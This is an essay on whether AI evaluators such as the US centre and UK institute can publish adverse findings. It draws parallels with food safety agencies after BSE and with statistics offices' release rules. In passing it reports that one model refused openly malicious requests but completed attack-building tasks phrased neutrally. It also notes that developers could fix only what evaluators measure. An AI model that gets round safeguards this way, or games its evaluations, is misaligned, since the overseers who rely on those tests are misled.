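The agencies finished the voluntary testing framework in August without disclosing its terms. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested it under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. In September the White House science policy office released 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found little legible beyond the names of Kratsios and Ethan Klein, the government's chief technology officer. Marcus is a cognitive scientist who often criticizes the AI industry, but anyone can check the redactions in the pages Protect Democracy posted.

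The two sides then agreed on the production of more records. Around the end of October, the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads, wrote to the group declining to hand over key documents despite the agreement, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Protect Democracy's lead lawyer, Deana El-Mallawany, argued that secret criteria for government action on AI invite corruption and avoidable mistakes. Her argument is strongest for the rules themselves, because a government can have good reasons to hide a test question that would help an attacker, but few to hide who decides, how a company can appeal, or whether the public will ever see a result. The lawsuit concerns the framework, which was still not public three months after its deadline. It does not cover the centre's unpublished reports, so a win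 for Protect Democracy might reveal the rules without releasing any adverse findings.

### The reported line to the White House

On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to one of its own offices. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), relied on two former government officials who wanted to protect current staff from reprisals. In July Commerce had expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but the centre still had none.

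Critics told the Associated Press that political staff might change or tone down findings to suit the industry. An informal request to see a draft adds to that risk because, unlike a formal transfer, it may leave no document that Congress could ask about, and it gives a scientist who objects no written order to challenge.

Others thought that being closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, both of which it needs. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's budget, according to the Associated Press. Transformer put the total for 2026 at about $15 million, because it included half of a two-year government loan. The centre also played a small part in the decision on Anthropic's models, which suggests that its results were not reaching the people in charge.

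But an evaluator with more influence does not necessarily publish more. The UK institute's warning of 29 November became public with the help of a prime minister who agreed with it. White House staff who receive the American centre's findings directly could act on them faster, but they would also learn sooner which findings they might want to keep private.

The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. Its statement referred instead to the Super Intelligence Force. Trump had announced the force in early October after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

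### Did the centre stop publishing?

The three assessments of Chinese models came out between 17 July and 17 September, so the Associated Press was literally wrong when it wrote in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. NIST also lists two newer documents under the centre's new name. One describes how to prepare for incidents while training and testing AI. The other is a draft, open for comment until 22 February 2027, on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things.

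The centre did not stop publishing model assessments completely after the reported instruction, and it published them faster than before. It released three in the 252 days from the end of September 2025 to 9 June 2026, and three more in the following 100 days. The increase is probably explained by Chinese companies releasing several strong models that summer.

Officials could still have imposed a short pause in June and lifted it five weeks later, perhaps because of Budd's letter, since the centre published no assessment between 1 May and 17 July. But it had also gone 140 days without an assessment between December and May, before anyone reported an instruction to stop publishing. The centre publishes so few assessments that outsiders can't tell a pause from an ordinary gap. The 52 days without one before the Associated Press story don't settle the question either.

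The remaining possibility is that the instruction covered reports on American models, or on any model tested under an agreement with its developer. That would fit everything the centre has published since June, but it would also fit the 17 months before, when the centre published no separate report on an American model either. Officials may have prohibited something the centre had already stopped doing, or blocked the first such report in more than a year. To tell which, outsiders would need to know which drafts were ready on 9 June.

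### Security, turf or protection

The Journal's sources described the order as a security pause, which is partly plausible. The government was building classified tests, and Mythos was good enough at hacking that Anthropic had limited its release. But the centre's report on GLM-5.2 included Mythos Preview's score for turning software flaws into working attacks, five weeks after fears about that model had supposedly led to the pause. The report also showed that GLM-5.2 refused openly malicious requests but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building attacks without such wording. An attacker who has downloaded the model would find that more useful than a general statement that an American model's safeguards are weak.

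The security case is stronger for unreleased American models, whose developers can still fix their faults. It is weaker for released ones, because the UK institute published critical results about them throughout the summer and autumn. If American officials thought such results were too dangerous to publish, the British publications should have worried them too. British and American evaluators could reasonably set different limits on what they publish, but no American official has publicly explained what the American limit is.

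The timing and the text of the order support the turf explanation. The Post reported the struggle in May, the order then gave the main decisions to the NSA and other security agencies, and the reported instruction came a week later. The Journal described the order as a win for Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and for Cairncross, who also helped give the instruction. Some officials told the Journal that the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. Public reports had made the centre known to Congress and the press, so stopping them would weaken the centre as a rival.

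Most of that account comes from unnamed people, and the officials who lost had reason to describe a security decision as a power grab. The winners also disagreed with each other. According to sources in Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), by mid-June Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency. Huston insisted that the president's team was working closely together. A turf dispute also explains who gained control of the centre's reports better than why they would allow some and block others.

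A wish to protect American companies would explain only part of that choice. Reports on Chinese models continued, Lutnick publicly cited the Kimi K3 results as evidence of American leadership, and praise for Anthropic's safeguards also reached the public. But an administration intent on protecting Anthropic is unlikely to have called it a supply chain risk or restricted its products, both of which did more damage than a critical test report would have. OpenAI, which might also have gained from silence, had asked the government to strengthen the centre a week before the Journal's story. Officials might still want to protect the reputation of American AI as a whole while punishing one company. That motive is harder to rule out, but it does not explain why the centre stopped publishing evidence of Chinese censorship, which would have helped American companies abroad.

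The published record best fits a selective rule that would let the centre publish on Chinese models and testing methods, but keep results about American models within government unless they served as a comparison. Such a rule most likely came from the contest between agencies, with the security agencies' usual preference for secrecy determining what the centre could still release. The order's nondisclosure provision would have the same effect even if nobody wanted to spare a company embarrassment. The motive is much less certain than the selectivity, because the evidence for the motive is mostly anonymous accounts, while the selectivity is visible in documents.

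### How far one case can be taken

If the Journal's report is accurate, even officials outside an American evaluator's parent department can stop it from publishing, without changing a law or giving a public reason. Nobody is known to have invoked the Commerce rules on research, so the case doesn't show whether they would have worked.

The case does not show that the centre had an adverse finding ready to publish. It is also weak evidence of how often governments suppress such findings, because this instruction became known only when someone told a reporter. Another evaluator might receive the same instruction without the public finding out if its staff kept quiet. The case also does not test a legal right to publish, since the centre never had one.

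The episode complicates the usual worry that Commerce's dual mandate would lead it to silence its own testers. In the reported version of events, Commerce resisted the intelligence agencies' bid to take over testing, and the instruction to stop came at least partly from a White House security official. Commerce may have been defending its own territory more than the public's right to know, and it did not visibly defend the reports. Still, according to Transformer, some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, War or State Department, partly to separate it from Commerce's growth mission. A move to the War Department would put the centre under the same secretary as the NSA, whose classified tests reportedly prompted the pause.

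## Food safety: from the BSE crisis to agencies with a right to publish

Britain's Food Standards Agency has had a legal right to publish since 2000, a right the US centre has never had. Parliament created the agency after the agriculture ministry, which both supported farmers and protected consumers, had lost the public's trust over BSE.

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease, is a fatal brain disease that spread among British cattle in the 1980s through feed containing the remains of other cattle. People could develop a human form, variant CJD, most likely from contaminated beef products. It has killed nearly 180 people in Britain.

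### Six months of secrecy

In the summer of 1985 Carol Richardson, a junior pathologist at the government's Central Veterinary Laboratory, saw unusual damage in a cow's brain and recognised that it resembled scrapie, a disease of sheep. According to Times Higher Education's *Bad news travelled too slowly*, the news took 21 months to reach the government's chief veterinary epidemiologist, who then had to find the cause. Secrecy explains only the last part of that delay, because the laboratory did not recognise the disease as new until late 1986.

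In December 1986 Raymond Bradley, head of pathology at the Central Veterinary Laboratory, warned his superiors in a confidential memo that a cattle form of scrapie could badly damage exports and might have implications for people. The BSE Inquiry (2000), a public investigation led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that the agriculture ministry's veterinary service kept information about the disease from the public during the first half of 1987, and concluded that it should not have done so.

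The Herald's *Officials feared public alarm about BSE* reported from the inquiry's hearings that ministers first heard of BSE on 5 June 1987, so no minister can have ordered the embargo at the start. Shortly afterwards J. C. Suich, who ran the ministry's animal health division, warned a junior minister that other countries might become alarmed and ban British cattle, semen and embryos. Suich recommended only that, until more was known, the ministry try to keep publicity "well-informed and not unduly alarmist".

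The embargo kept information from the public and also slowed the investigation. Vets who had not heard of the disease had little reason to look for it or send brains to the laboratory, and the inquiry found that the secrecy delayed data collection on its spread. Many leading experts on cattle diseases and brain pathology heard about it only by word of mouth.

The epidemiologist, John Wilesmith, needed about six months from mid-1987 to conclude that feed was the cause. If he had started in December 1986, he might have done so sooner, though he would have had fewer cases to study. Cattle went on eating the feed until the government banned it in July 1988.

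### What the inquiry blamed, and what it rejected

The BSE Inquiry found that the ministry had no policy of favouring producers at consumers' expense, although the story is often told that way. It also found that the government had not lied and that most of the people responsible for responding to BSE deserved credit. It judged the government's safeguards sensible but often late and badly enforced.

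Its main criticism was that officials, who sincerely believed the risk to people was remote, were so anxious to prevent a scare that they did not explain that the risk might be real. In 1989 an expert working party led by the zoologist Richard Southwood had also judged the risk remote, but warned that the consequences would be extremely serious if it was wrong. Ministers and officials repeated that the risk was remote far more often than they repeated the warning.

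This also weakened the safeguards. From 1989 slaughterhouses had to remove the parts of cattle most likely to carry the disease, such as the brain and spinal cord. Workers who repeatedly hear that beef is safe have less reason to do this carefully, and the inquiry found that nobody had properly explained the possible danger to the people who carried out and enforced the rule.

In March 1996 the health secretary told Parliament that BSE had probably infected people. The public felt betrayed and became less willing to believe official statements about other risks. The Phillips inquiry concluded that governments earn trust by being open, including about what they don't know, and that advisory committees should publish their advice and their reasoning.

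Patrick van Zwanenberg and Erik Millstone, scholars of science policy who studied the same events, disputed the inquiry's gentler findings and argued that the ministry had shaped scientific advice to protect the beef market. The disagreement is partly about what counts as favouring an industry. In 1987 a public panic would have meant a fall in beef sales, so an official who held back a warning to prevent needless panic would have written much the same memo as one who wanted to protect sales. A dual mandate can therefore lead to secrecy even if everyone involved believes they are protecting the public.

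### A power to publish "whatever its source"

Shortly before the 1997 election, Tony Blair asked the nutrition scientist Philip James to design a new food agency. In his report that May, James argued that the ministry's two roles conflicted and that its secrecy had damaged public confidence in it. He proposed a separate body whose first duty would be to public health. The Food Standards Agency opened in April 2000 as a government department without a minister at its head. By law its main objective is to protect public health from risks in food and otherwise to protect consumers' interests, and it has no matching duty to help food companies grow.

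Section 19 of the *Food Standards Act 1999* lets the agency publish its advice to ministers, the results of its monitoring and any other information it holds, "whatever its source". The agency can choose how to publish, but it must first consider whether confidentiality outweighs the public interest. The agency, rather than a minister or the company concerned, makes that judgement.

The agency cannot publish if another statute or an EU obligation forbids it, or if doing so would be a contempt of court, and it must respect data protection law. No other prohibition applies, so a promise of confidentiality in a contract apparently would not prevent publication. When the agency publishes information about how well local councils and other authorities enforce food law, it does not have to weigh their interest in confidentiality, even if the information would embarrass them.

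The *Food Standards Act 1999* lets the agency publish its advice to ministers. Ministers can still reject that advice, but the Act's official notes explain that the ability to publish it would be important to the agency's influence and independence. A minister who ignores private advice faces no consequences until something goes wrong.

If the UK AI institute had the same power to publish, its director could publish a test result despite a nondisclosure agreement with the developer. The Official Secrets Act would probably still apply, since it is a statute.

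The food agency's independence has limits too. Section 19 allows the agency to publish but doesn't require it to, so its board can lawfully choose not to. Ministers appoint the board, and they can issue directions if the agency fails to perform its duties, according to InforMEA's summary of the law, *Food Standards Act 1999* (1999). A government can also take away some of the agency's work. In 2010, after the agency had spent years arguing with food companies over traffic-light labels, the new coalition government moved nutrition policy in England to the health department. The agency kept its right to publish, but it was no longer responsible for much of the work that had annoyed the industry.

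The Food Standards Agency's board makes decisions in public. Hansard's *BSE Inquiry Report* (2000) records that when the government received the Phillips report in October 2000, ministers told the Commons that the agency's chairman would discuss the report's lessons at a public meeting. The practice has continued, and the agency's *Minutes 26 March 2025 Board Meeting* (2025) records that it had received eight questions from outsiders about the papers on the agenda and promised a full written answer to each. If the board decides not to publish something, it has to make that decision in public, though open meetings don't compel it to publish.

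### Naming the supermarkets

In 2014 the agency had to decide whether to publish adverse findings about most of Britain's large supermarkets. Campylobacter was the country's leading cause of bacterial food poisoning. A survey in 2007 and 2008 had found it on 65% of chickens in shops, according to the Food Standards Agency (2013). In 2010 the industry agreed to cut the share of highly contaminated birds from 27% to 10% by 2015. A bird counted as highly contaminated if it had more than 1,000 bacterial colonies per gram of skin. By 2013 the industry had made no progress.

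The agency therefore began a survey of about 4,000 chickens in February 2014 and promised to publish results every three months with the retailers' names. The first set was due in June or July. On 23 July its board decided to leave the names out until it had a full year of data. Food Manufacture's *FSA defends campylobacter ‘name and shame’ U-turn* (2014) reported that the agency's policy director, Steve Wearne, told the meeting there was "legitimate concern expressed by industry and other government departments" that people would misread a single quarter's results.

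Critics suspected that the statistics were an excuse. A professor at Sussex University said the decision showed that the agency's independence was "entirely illusory", in a Guardian article reposted in the Jewish Vegetarian Society's *Revealed*. The consumer group Which? demanded the full data. Later the health secretary, Jeremy Hunt, admitted that a Tesco director who had once headed the agency had contacted the government that summer to argue against publication, according to a Guardian report relayed in barfblog's *UK Health Secretary admits call from Tesco boss over chicken Campylobacter tests*. In public, the government sided with the agency. Its *Campylobacter government response* of 6 August 2014 supported naming retailers as soon as the agency had enough data.

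The agency released the first results that month without names. On 5 September it changed its mind again and said it would name retailers in the quarterly results, as reported in The Grocer's *The FSA will now name retailers in its campylobacter survey*. In Research Professional News' *FSA disappointed by food retailers anonymity request* (2014), the agency's chief executive, Catherine Brown, called it "disappointing" that the British Retail Consortium had again pressed the agency to hold back the results and had questioned a sampling plan the agency had consulted it on. The agency published the names in November.

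The table shows the share of each retailer's chickens that were highly contaminated. The half-year figures and ranges come from the Food Standards Agency's *Year 1 of a UK-wide survey of campylobacter contamination on fresh chickens* (2015), and the full-year figures come from Wearne's board paper, *Update on the Campylobacter Campaign* (2015).

| Retailer | Chickens tested, half-year | Highly contaminated, half-year (95% range) | Highly contaminated, full year |
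|---|---|---|---|
| Tesco | 607 | 11% (9–14) | 12.8% |
| Sainsbury's | 300 | 14% (11–19) | 16.4% |
| Waitrose | 70 | 16% (8–25) | 18.4% |
| Co-op | 171 | 19% (14–25) | 19.1% |
| Morrisons | 179 | 21% (16–28) | 22.0% |
| M&S | 68 | 22% (13–33) | 17.4% |
| Asda | 312 | 28% (23–33) | 29.7% |
| All retailers, including others | 1,995 | 18% (17–20) | 19.4% |

These figures can be used to check the agency's excuse. The agency tested 853 chickens in the first quarter. If Waitrose's share was the same as over the full year, about 24 of them were from Waitrose, and a true rate of 16% could easily have produced a measured rate anywhere from 4% to 33%. Even after six months, M&S looked second worst of the seven named chains, but by the end of the year it was third best. The fear of misleading league tables was therefore reasonable for the small chains. It was much less reasonable for Tesco and Asda,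 which had perhaps 260 and 140 chickens in the first quarter, probably enough to show that Asda's were worse.

The agency eventually waited for a second quarter of data and printed the margin of error beside each name, which it could have promised to do in July. An AI evaluator with a shaky early result has the same option, and a director who cites uncertainty as a reason to withhold a result altogether should have to explain why a margin of error wouldn't be enough.

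Tesco had the best results, so if its director was trying to protect the company from a bad one, he was arguing against figures that would have helped it. He may not have known how Tesco would compare with its rivals, or he may have feared headlines about chicken in general. A company's objection to a report is therefore poor evidence of what the report contains.

The affair delayed the names by four or five months. Without the protests the delay would have been close to a year, since the full-year results came out in May 2015. The legal right to publish did not prevent the first retreat, which the board itself chose, but it allowed the board to reverse its decision in September without a minister's permission. The open meeting also helped, because outsiders learned there from the agency's own policy director that other departments had objected, whereas the evidence of pressure on the US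 centre in 2026 came from anonymous sources.

### What happened to the chickens

Agency officials thought naming had worked. Wearne told the board in July 2015 that it had been "the strongest lever" for persuading the industry to act. Several chains published their own plans and test results. Morrisons reported that its rate had fallen from 11.3% to 2.3%, partly because it had changed suppliers.

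The first independent sign of improvement in the shops came that autumn. In the first quarter of the second year's survey, 14.9% of chickens were highly contaminated, down from 21.7% a year earlier, according to Food Manufacture's *FSA says industry must carry campylobacter costs* (2016). The Food Standards Agency's *Campylobacter data gathering survey* shows that the rate was 5.2% by late 2016 and stayed close to that in 2017 and 2018. This was nearly three-quarters lower than in the first full year.

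Naming probably helped, but it is hard to say how much. The agency was judging its own tactic. It was also running other campaigns at the time, including advice from more than 60 inspectors and vets on slaughterhouse practices, while some processors were paying farmers bonuses for uninfected flocks. The agency's separate tests at slaughterhouses had found no significant fall in highly contaminated birds by May 2015, six months after the first names appeared. In those tests, the share of birds with any campylobacter fell from 76% to 58% over two years, but part of that fall probably came before the naming.

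The agency tested skin from chickens' necks, which tend to be the dirtiest part of the bird, and processors began to trim it off. Trimming makes the chicken somewhat cleaner, but it also made results from before and after the change hard to compare, so the agency suspended its survey in 2016. AI developers could respond to a published score in the same way, by fixing exactly what the evaluator measures.

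In September 2017 the agency handed the routine testing to the nine largest retailers, which have since published their own results under its rules. It checked their results once, in late 2018, by testing about 50 chickens from each retailer. It found 5.8% highly contaminated, nearly twice the 3.1% that the retailers' own tests had found for the same months. The agency said some difference was to be expected because the laboratories were different and its own sample was smaller.

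Companies sometimes publish bad news about themselves under this arrangement. Tesco reported a rate of 9% for early 2020, above the agency's target of 7% (Whitworth, 2020, *Asda and Tesco's chicken Campylobacter results above FSA target*). The system resembles AI developers' system cards, except that the retailers follow the agency's common method.

### Assessing a risk and deciding what to do about it

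After BSE, European governments tried to separate two tasks that the British ministry had combined. Risk assessment is the scientific work of estimating how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. Risk management is deciding what to do about it, which also involves costs, employment and trade. A scientist who only assesses risk has less reason to soften a finding when the remedy would be expensive.

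Separating assessment from management has drawbacks. The US National Research Council, whose 1983 report did much to popularise the distinction, recommended keeping the two jobs conceptually distinct but advised against putting them in separate organisations. Assessors who never talk to managers may answer questions that nobody needs answered. Assessment also involves policy, because before scientists begin, someone has to choose which hazards to study and how much evidence justifies a warning.

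| Body | Who assesses the risk | Who decides what to do |
|---|---|---|
| British agriculture ministry before 2000 | Its own vets and advisory committees | The same ministry, with the health department |
| Food Standards Agency | The agency's scientists and advisory committees | The agency, or ministers where the law must change |
| Germany | Federal Institute for Risk Assessment | A separate federal office, the ministry and the states |
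| Netherlands | A protected office within the food authority | The authority's inspectors and ministers |
| European Union | European Food Safety Authority | The Commission and member states |
| UK AI institute | The institute | The developer, unless ministers step in |

The AI institute already has the separation that food reformers wanted, but it has no right to publish. Most food reformers also added openness, though the legal force they gave that openness varied.

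### Germany: free from instruction, but not always open

Germany created its Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) in 2002, after the country's first home-grown BSE cases had led two ministers to resign. The institute belongs to the agriculture ministry, which funds and supervises it, but its founding statute frees its scientific assessments and research from the ministry's instructions and gives it the task of informing the public about risks. Among food agencies, it is the closest model for an AI evaluator that stays inside a department, because it protects the scientists' conclusions without moving the scientists out of the ministry.

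A dispute over the weedkiller glyphosate tested the arrangement. In 2015 the World Health Organization's cancer agency classed it as probably carcinogenic, while the BfR, which was preparing the European Union's assessment, concluded that it was not expected to cause cancer. Critics later showed that the BfR's report had reproduced long passages from the manufacturers' application. The BfR replied that this was normal practice in such assessments and that it had checked the evidence itself.

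In 2019 the institute went to court to stop FragDenStaat, a German transparency group, from publishing a six-page BfR opinion on glyphosate and cancer, arguing that publication infringed its copyright. More than 40,000 people then asked the institute for copies. Courts in Cologne sided with FragDenStaat in 2020 and 2021.

No minister had ordered the institute to hide anything, and the minister of the day favoured keeping glyphosate on the market. The dispute is therefore weak evidence about whether the BfR could publish a finding that its ministry disliked. But it shows that scientists who are free from instruction may still want to control who reads their work. A government that gives an AI evaluator the German protection from instruction would need a separate rule on publication.

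### The Netherlands: protecting an assessment that someone has begun

The Dutch food authority is part of the ministry responsible for agriculture. A small office within the authority assesses risks, advises ministers and publishes its advice, and a statute has protected its independence since 2006. The rest of the authority inspects businesses and enforces the rules under the ministry's direction. Making one office independent is cheaper than building a new agency, and the office's scientists can still talk to the inspectors they work alongside.

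In the summer of 2017, shops across Europe withdrew millions of eggs containing traces of fipronil, an insecticide that a cleaning company had used illegally in Dutch henhouses. Belgium's agriculture minister accused the Dutch of having known since November 2016. The Dutch food safety authority admitted receiving an anonymous tip that month about fipronil in henhouses, but said it had then seen no sign of an acute danger to people who ate eggs. In 2018, a commission led by the former minister Winnie Sorgdrager concluded that neither the industry nor the authorities had given food safety enough priority.

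The statute was little help with that failure. It protects scientists from interference with their assessments, but when a tip reaches another part of the organisation, months can pass without anyone issuing a warning. An AI evaluator would have the same gap if its scientists could publish freely but other officials decided which models they tested.

### The European Food Safety Authority: a duty to publish

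When the European Union set up its food authority, EFSA, in 2002, it required the authority to publish certain information, whereas Britain had given its agency a power to publish. EFSA must publish its scientific opinions, including members' dissenting views, and its experts' declarations of interest. Companies can ask it to keep trade secrets confidential, but the law forbids it to withhold its conclusions about foreseeable effects on health.

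Such a line would also suit many AI evaluations. A developer's design details would stay private, but a conclusion that the model's safeguards fail would have to be published. The line would work less well where the conclusion itself could help attackers, which is rare in food safety.

EFSA published its conclusions but not all of the evidence behind them. It refused to release parts of the companies' own studies on glyphosate and cancer, citing the companies' commercial interests. Four members of the European Parliament sued, as did a researcher in a separate case. In March 2019 the EU's General Court ruled against EFSA in both cases, holding that the public interest in information about substances released into the environment took precedence over those commercial interests. The dispute mattered because outsiders who can read only EFSA's conclusions have to trust them without being able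 to check them.

By then more than a million Europeans had signed a petition for a ban on glyphosate and more openness about pesticide studies. Since March 2021, a law has required EFSA to publish most of the studies that companies submit. It also requires companies and their laboratories to notify EFSA when a study is commissioned to support an application. If a company then leaves that study out without a good reason, EFSA treats the application as invalid.

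This amounts to a register of tests, which makes it much harder for a company to run five studies and submit the best two. It works because companies need approval before they can sell the product, so they cannot opt out. The developers that the British and American evaluators test need no such approval, and could decline testing if they objected to a register.

### Buying a chicken and testing a model

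The Food Standards Agency arranged for people to buy more than 4,000 chickens in ordinary shops instead of asking supermarkets to supply them, so no retailer could threaten to withhold future samples. The closest equivalent in AI is a model with open weights, which evaluators can get without asking the developer.

An evaluator can also buy access to a released closed model, as any customer can. It would then test what the public uses, which is the right thing to test for many questions about safeguards. But the model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch the tests, close the account or change the model halfway through. The developer's terms of use may also forbid the attacks that an evaluator needs to try. Customers can't buy an unreleased model or a version without its trained refusals. An evaluator that relied on purchases could report that a product on sale was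 unsafe, but would lose the chance to have it fixed before launch.

Independent samples do not remove political pressure. The agency owned the chickens it tested, had a statutory right to publish and did not need the supermarkets' goodwill to repeat the survey, yet it still gave in to pressure for several weeks in 2014. Freeing AI evaluators from dependence on developers would therefore solve only part of their problem.

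Contamination in chicken is also easier to compare across companies than the safety of AI models. The agency used one laboratory method and one threshold for every retailer, so Asda could not plausibly say that it had faced a harder test than Tesco. AI evaluators have no agreed unit for how safe a model is, and a developer can often find another test on which its model does better. The campylobacter figures also contained nothing useful to criminals, so a security review would have had nothing to remove.

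BSE is a closer match in another respect, because warnings about AI systems escaping human control also combine uncertain harm with immediate cost. In 1987 the ministry's scientists could neither confirm nor rule out a danger to people, and speaking up would have hurt the export trade at once. Restricting information to a small group can also prevent the people best placed to see a result's significance from recognising it, as happened when the vets who met sick cattle had not heard of the disease. The UK AI institute's code names and need-to-know groups carry that risk. However, the British public could read the institute's warning of November 2026 within about a day, but had to wait until 1996 for a comparably frank statement about beef.

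## Statistics offices: how release was taken out of ministers' hands

On 7 August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) announced that employers had added far fewer jobs in May and June than it had first estimated. These were its largest downward revisions since August 2025, when President Trump fired the bureau's head over similar ones (Mutikani, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, 2026).

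Statistics offices regularly publish figures that hurt the governments that pay for them. In most rich democracies a professional statistician, not a minister, decides when these figures come out and how they are worded. The Food Standards Agency's board could delay its supermarket results in 2014 by changing its mind, but a statistics office can't delay a figure as easily because its release dates are public.

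### How a figure reaches the public

American practice grew out of a 1971 dispute over unemployment figures. President Nixon's labor secretary praised a small fall in unemployment, while Harold Goldstein, a career statistician at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, told reporters that it was only marginally significant. The secretary soon ended the bureau's press briefings. Congress responded by calling the bureau's officials to testify every month about unemployment. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued Directive 3, which separates the release of major economic figures from political comment on them. OMB's *Statistical Policy Directive No. 4* (2008) set similar rules for the other products of federal statistical agencies.

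Under these rules, an agency publishes a calendar of its regular releases before each year begins. A minister then can't choose a busy news day for a release. Outsiders also know from the calendar that a result exists and notice if it is missing, so a ministry gains little by hiding it.

The agency's staff then compile the figure, and the agency decides when it is final. Directive 4 makes statistical agencies "directly and solely responsible" for the content, quality and dissemination of their products, unless a statute provides otherwise. It also gives them sole responsibility for timing.

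Politicians see the figure only after that. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, described its procedure in 2004. It sent its main figures to the president, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers, once its staff had approved them and prepared the copies for the public. No policy official outside the bureau could review the estimates or the press release. A president who first hears of a bad figure at that stage can prepare a reply, but has little time to ask for changes. Directive 4 also requires the agency to publish immediately if someone breaks an embargo.

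Everyone else gets the figure at the same moment, with a press release that describes it without discussing policy. Ministers comment separately and later. Officials in the parent department may read the draft press release, but only to check that it contains no policy statements, though a determined official could probably use that check to object to the wording.

Directive 3 long required executive branch staff to wait an hour after release before commenting on the 36 most important economic series, which Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)* tracks. Axios' *The rule that silences the White House on economic data* (2022) reported that some officials found this outdated. OMB proposed halving the wait, as the American Statistical Association's *Comment on Statistical Policy Directive No. 3* (2023) records, and issued a new version of the directive in 2024. The rule depends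 on the president's willingness to follow it. In June 2018 Trump, who had seen the monthly jobs figures the night before, tweeted an hour before their release that he was looking forward to them. Traders correctly guessed that the news was good, and there was no penalty for a president who broke the rule.

### What the laws provide

Britain's *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* created the UK Statistics Authority, a board that answers to Parliament instead of a minister and must publish a Code of Practice. The Code gives the National Statistician, or the chief statistician in each ministry, sole authority over the content and timing of releases. The Authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation, checks compliance with the Code.

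Ministers kept the power to set the rules on pre-release access, which the Act forbids the Code to cover. The UK Statistics Authority's *Pre-release access* explains that Cabinet Office ministers set these rules and ministers in the devolved governments set their own. The Cabinet Office's 2008 order allows ministers and officials to see figures up to 24 hours early. According to Civil Service World's *PASC calls for legislation to control pre-release access to statistics*, a parliamentary committee asked the government to give the authority control of the rules and to show figures to fewer people, only a few hours ahead. Governments have kept that control. The *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007* defines pre-release access as access to statistics "in their final form", so the time limit does not cover an official who sees a draft to check it.

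The European Union adopted its statistics regulation in 2009 and strengthened it in 2015 after a scandal over Greek deficit figures. The regulation makes the head of each national statistics office solely responsible for methods and for the content and timing of releases of European statistics. The head may not take instructions from a government. Governments must appoint heads on professional grounds alone and may not remove them for reasons that compromise the office's independence. The EU can also fine countries for misreporting deficit figures, and in 2015 it fined Spain €18.93 million because authorities in Valencia had misreported health spending.

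The newest American rule is a 2024 OMB regulation, known to statisticians as the Trust Regulation. It covers 16 recognised agencies and units, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fundamental Responsibilities of Recognized Statistical Agencies and Units, the Trust Regulation* (2025). Federal News Network's *OMB regulation sets standards for ‘trustworthy’ government statistics* puts their full-time staff numbers at between ten and 7,000. Each one decides what to publish, what the publication contains and when it comes out. The parent department must not require anyone outside the agency to clear the content. It must also let the agency answer questions from Congress and the press about its figures, except on policy, budgets, management and legal matters.

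The regulation's clauses on budgets and websites may matter as much. The parent department must present the agency's budget request separately, so that Congress can see any cut. If the department and the agency conclude that the request is too small for the agency's duties, they must explain this to OMB in writing. The agency must also be able to update its own website without relying on a departmental official. The US AI centre has no such guarantee, and its announcement of agreements with companies disappeared from a government website in May 2026.

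| Protection | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides content and timing | National Statistician, or a ministry's chief statistician | Head of the national statistics office | Head of the statistical agency |
| Release dates | Public at least four weeks ahead | Public in advance | Annual calendar, public before the year begins |
| Early access for politicians | Up to 24 hours in ministries; almost none at the national office since 2017 | Must be limited, justified and public | The president sees the main economic figures early |
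| Outside check | Office for Statistics Regulation | Eurostat and an advisory board | Inspectors general of parent departments |
| Protection from dismissal | Ordinary civil service rules for ministry statisticians | Reasons must not compromise independence | Varies; the president can remove the head of the BLS at any time |

The Trust Regulation took effect on 10 December 2024, and the government's list, *Laws, Policies, and Guidance Relevant to the U.S. Federal Statistical System*, still included it in August 2026. But departments have until 10 December 2026 to change any policies that conflict with it, and routine compliance reviews cannot start before then. A council of statistical agencies can ask for an earlier review. The council is chaired by the chief statistician, who since January 2026 has been an OMB official whom Trump had also nominated to lead the consumer finance regulator,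 according to Bloomberg Government's *Stuart Levenbach, Trump’s CFPB Choice, Is Now Chief Statistician* (2026). So the regulation may go two years without a formal check on whether departments obey it, in the period when American statistics have come under the most pressure.

### Statisticians inside ministries

The closest parallel to an AI evaluator is a team of statisticians inside a policy ministry. Britain has many such teams because its statistical system has historically been decentralised, according to HM Treasury's notes on the *Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007*. A ministry's chief statistician is paid by the ministry, works alongside the officials whose policies the figures measure, and may hope for promotion there. But they answer to the National Statistician on professional questions.

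The arrangement can hold even when the timing is awkward for ministers. In March 2025 statisticians at the Department for Work and Pensions reported that a record 4.5 million children were living in relative poverty after housing costs. They published on a date they had already announced, which fell one day after the chancellor confirmed benefit cuts that the department itself expected to push another 50,000 children into poverty.

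The system has also failed in public. In December 2008 the prime minister's office and the Home Office wanted good news about knife crime, and published hospital figures that statisticians had not finished checking. The statisticians responsible had objected, with the National Statistician's support, but were overruled. The next day Michael Scholar, who chaired the UK Statistics Authority, wrote to the prime minister's office to complain of a "premature, irregular and selective" release, and published his letter. The home secretary apologised to the Commons. Scholar couldn't have stopped the release, but he made it do the government more harm than good, which was possible only because the statisticians had an outsider to tell.

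These protections cover statistics but not everything else a ministry's analysts write. In 2019 the Department for Work and Pensions promised to publish an evaluation of whether cutting people's benefits as a punishment got them into work, but in 2022 ministers refused. The department released it in April 2023, after the information commissioner intervened. It showed that people who lost benefits took longer to find work and earned less. The department had withheld this study even though it published embarrassing statistics on schedule. A report on an AI model is more like the study, because it answers a single question and has no fixed publication date, so somebody has to decide when it is ready.

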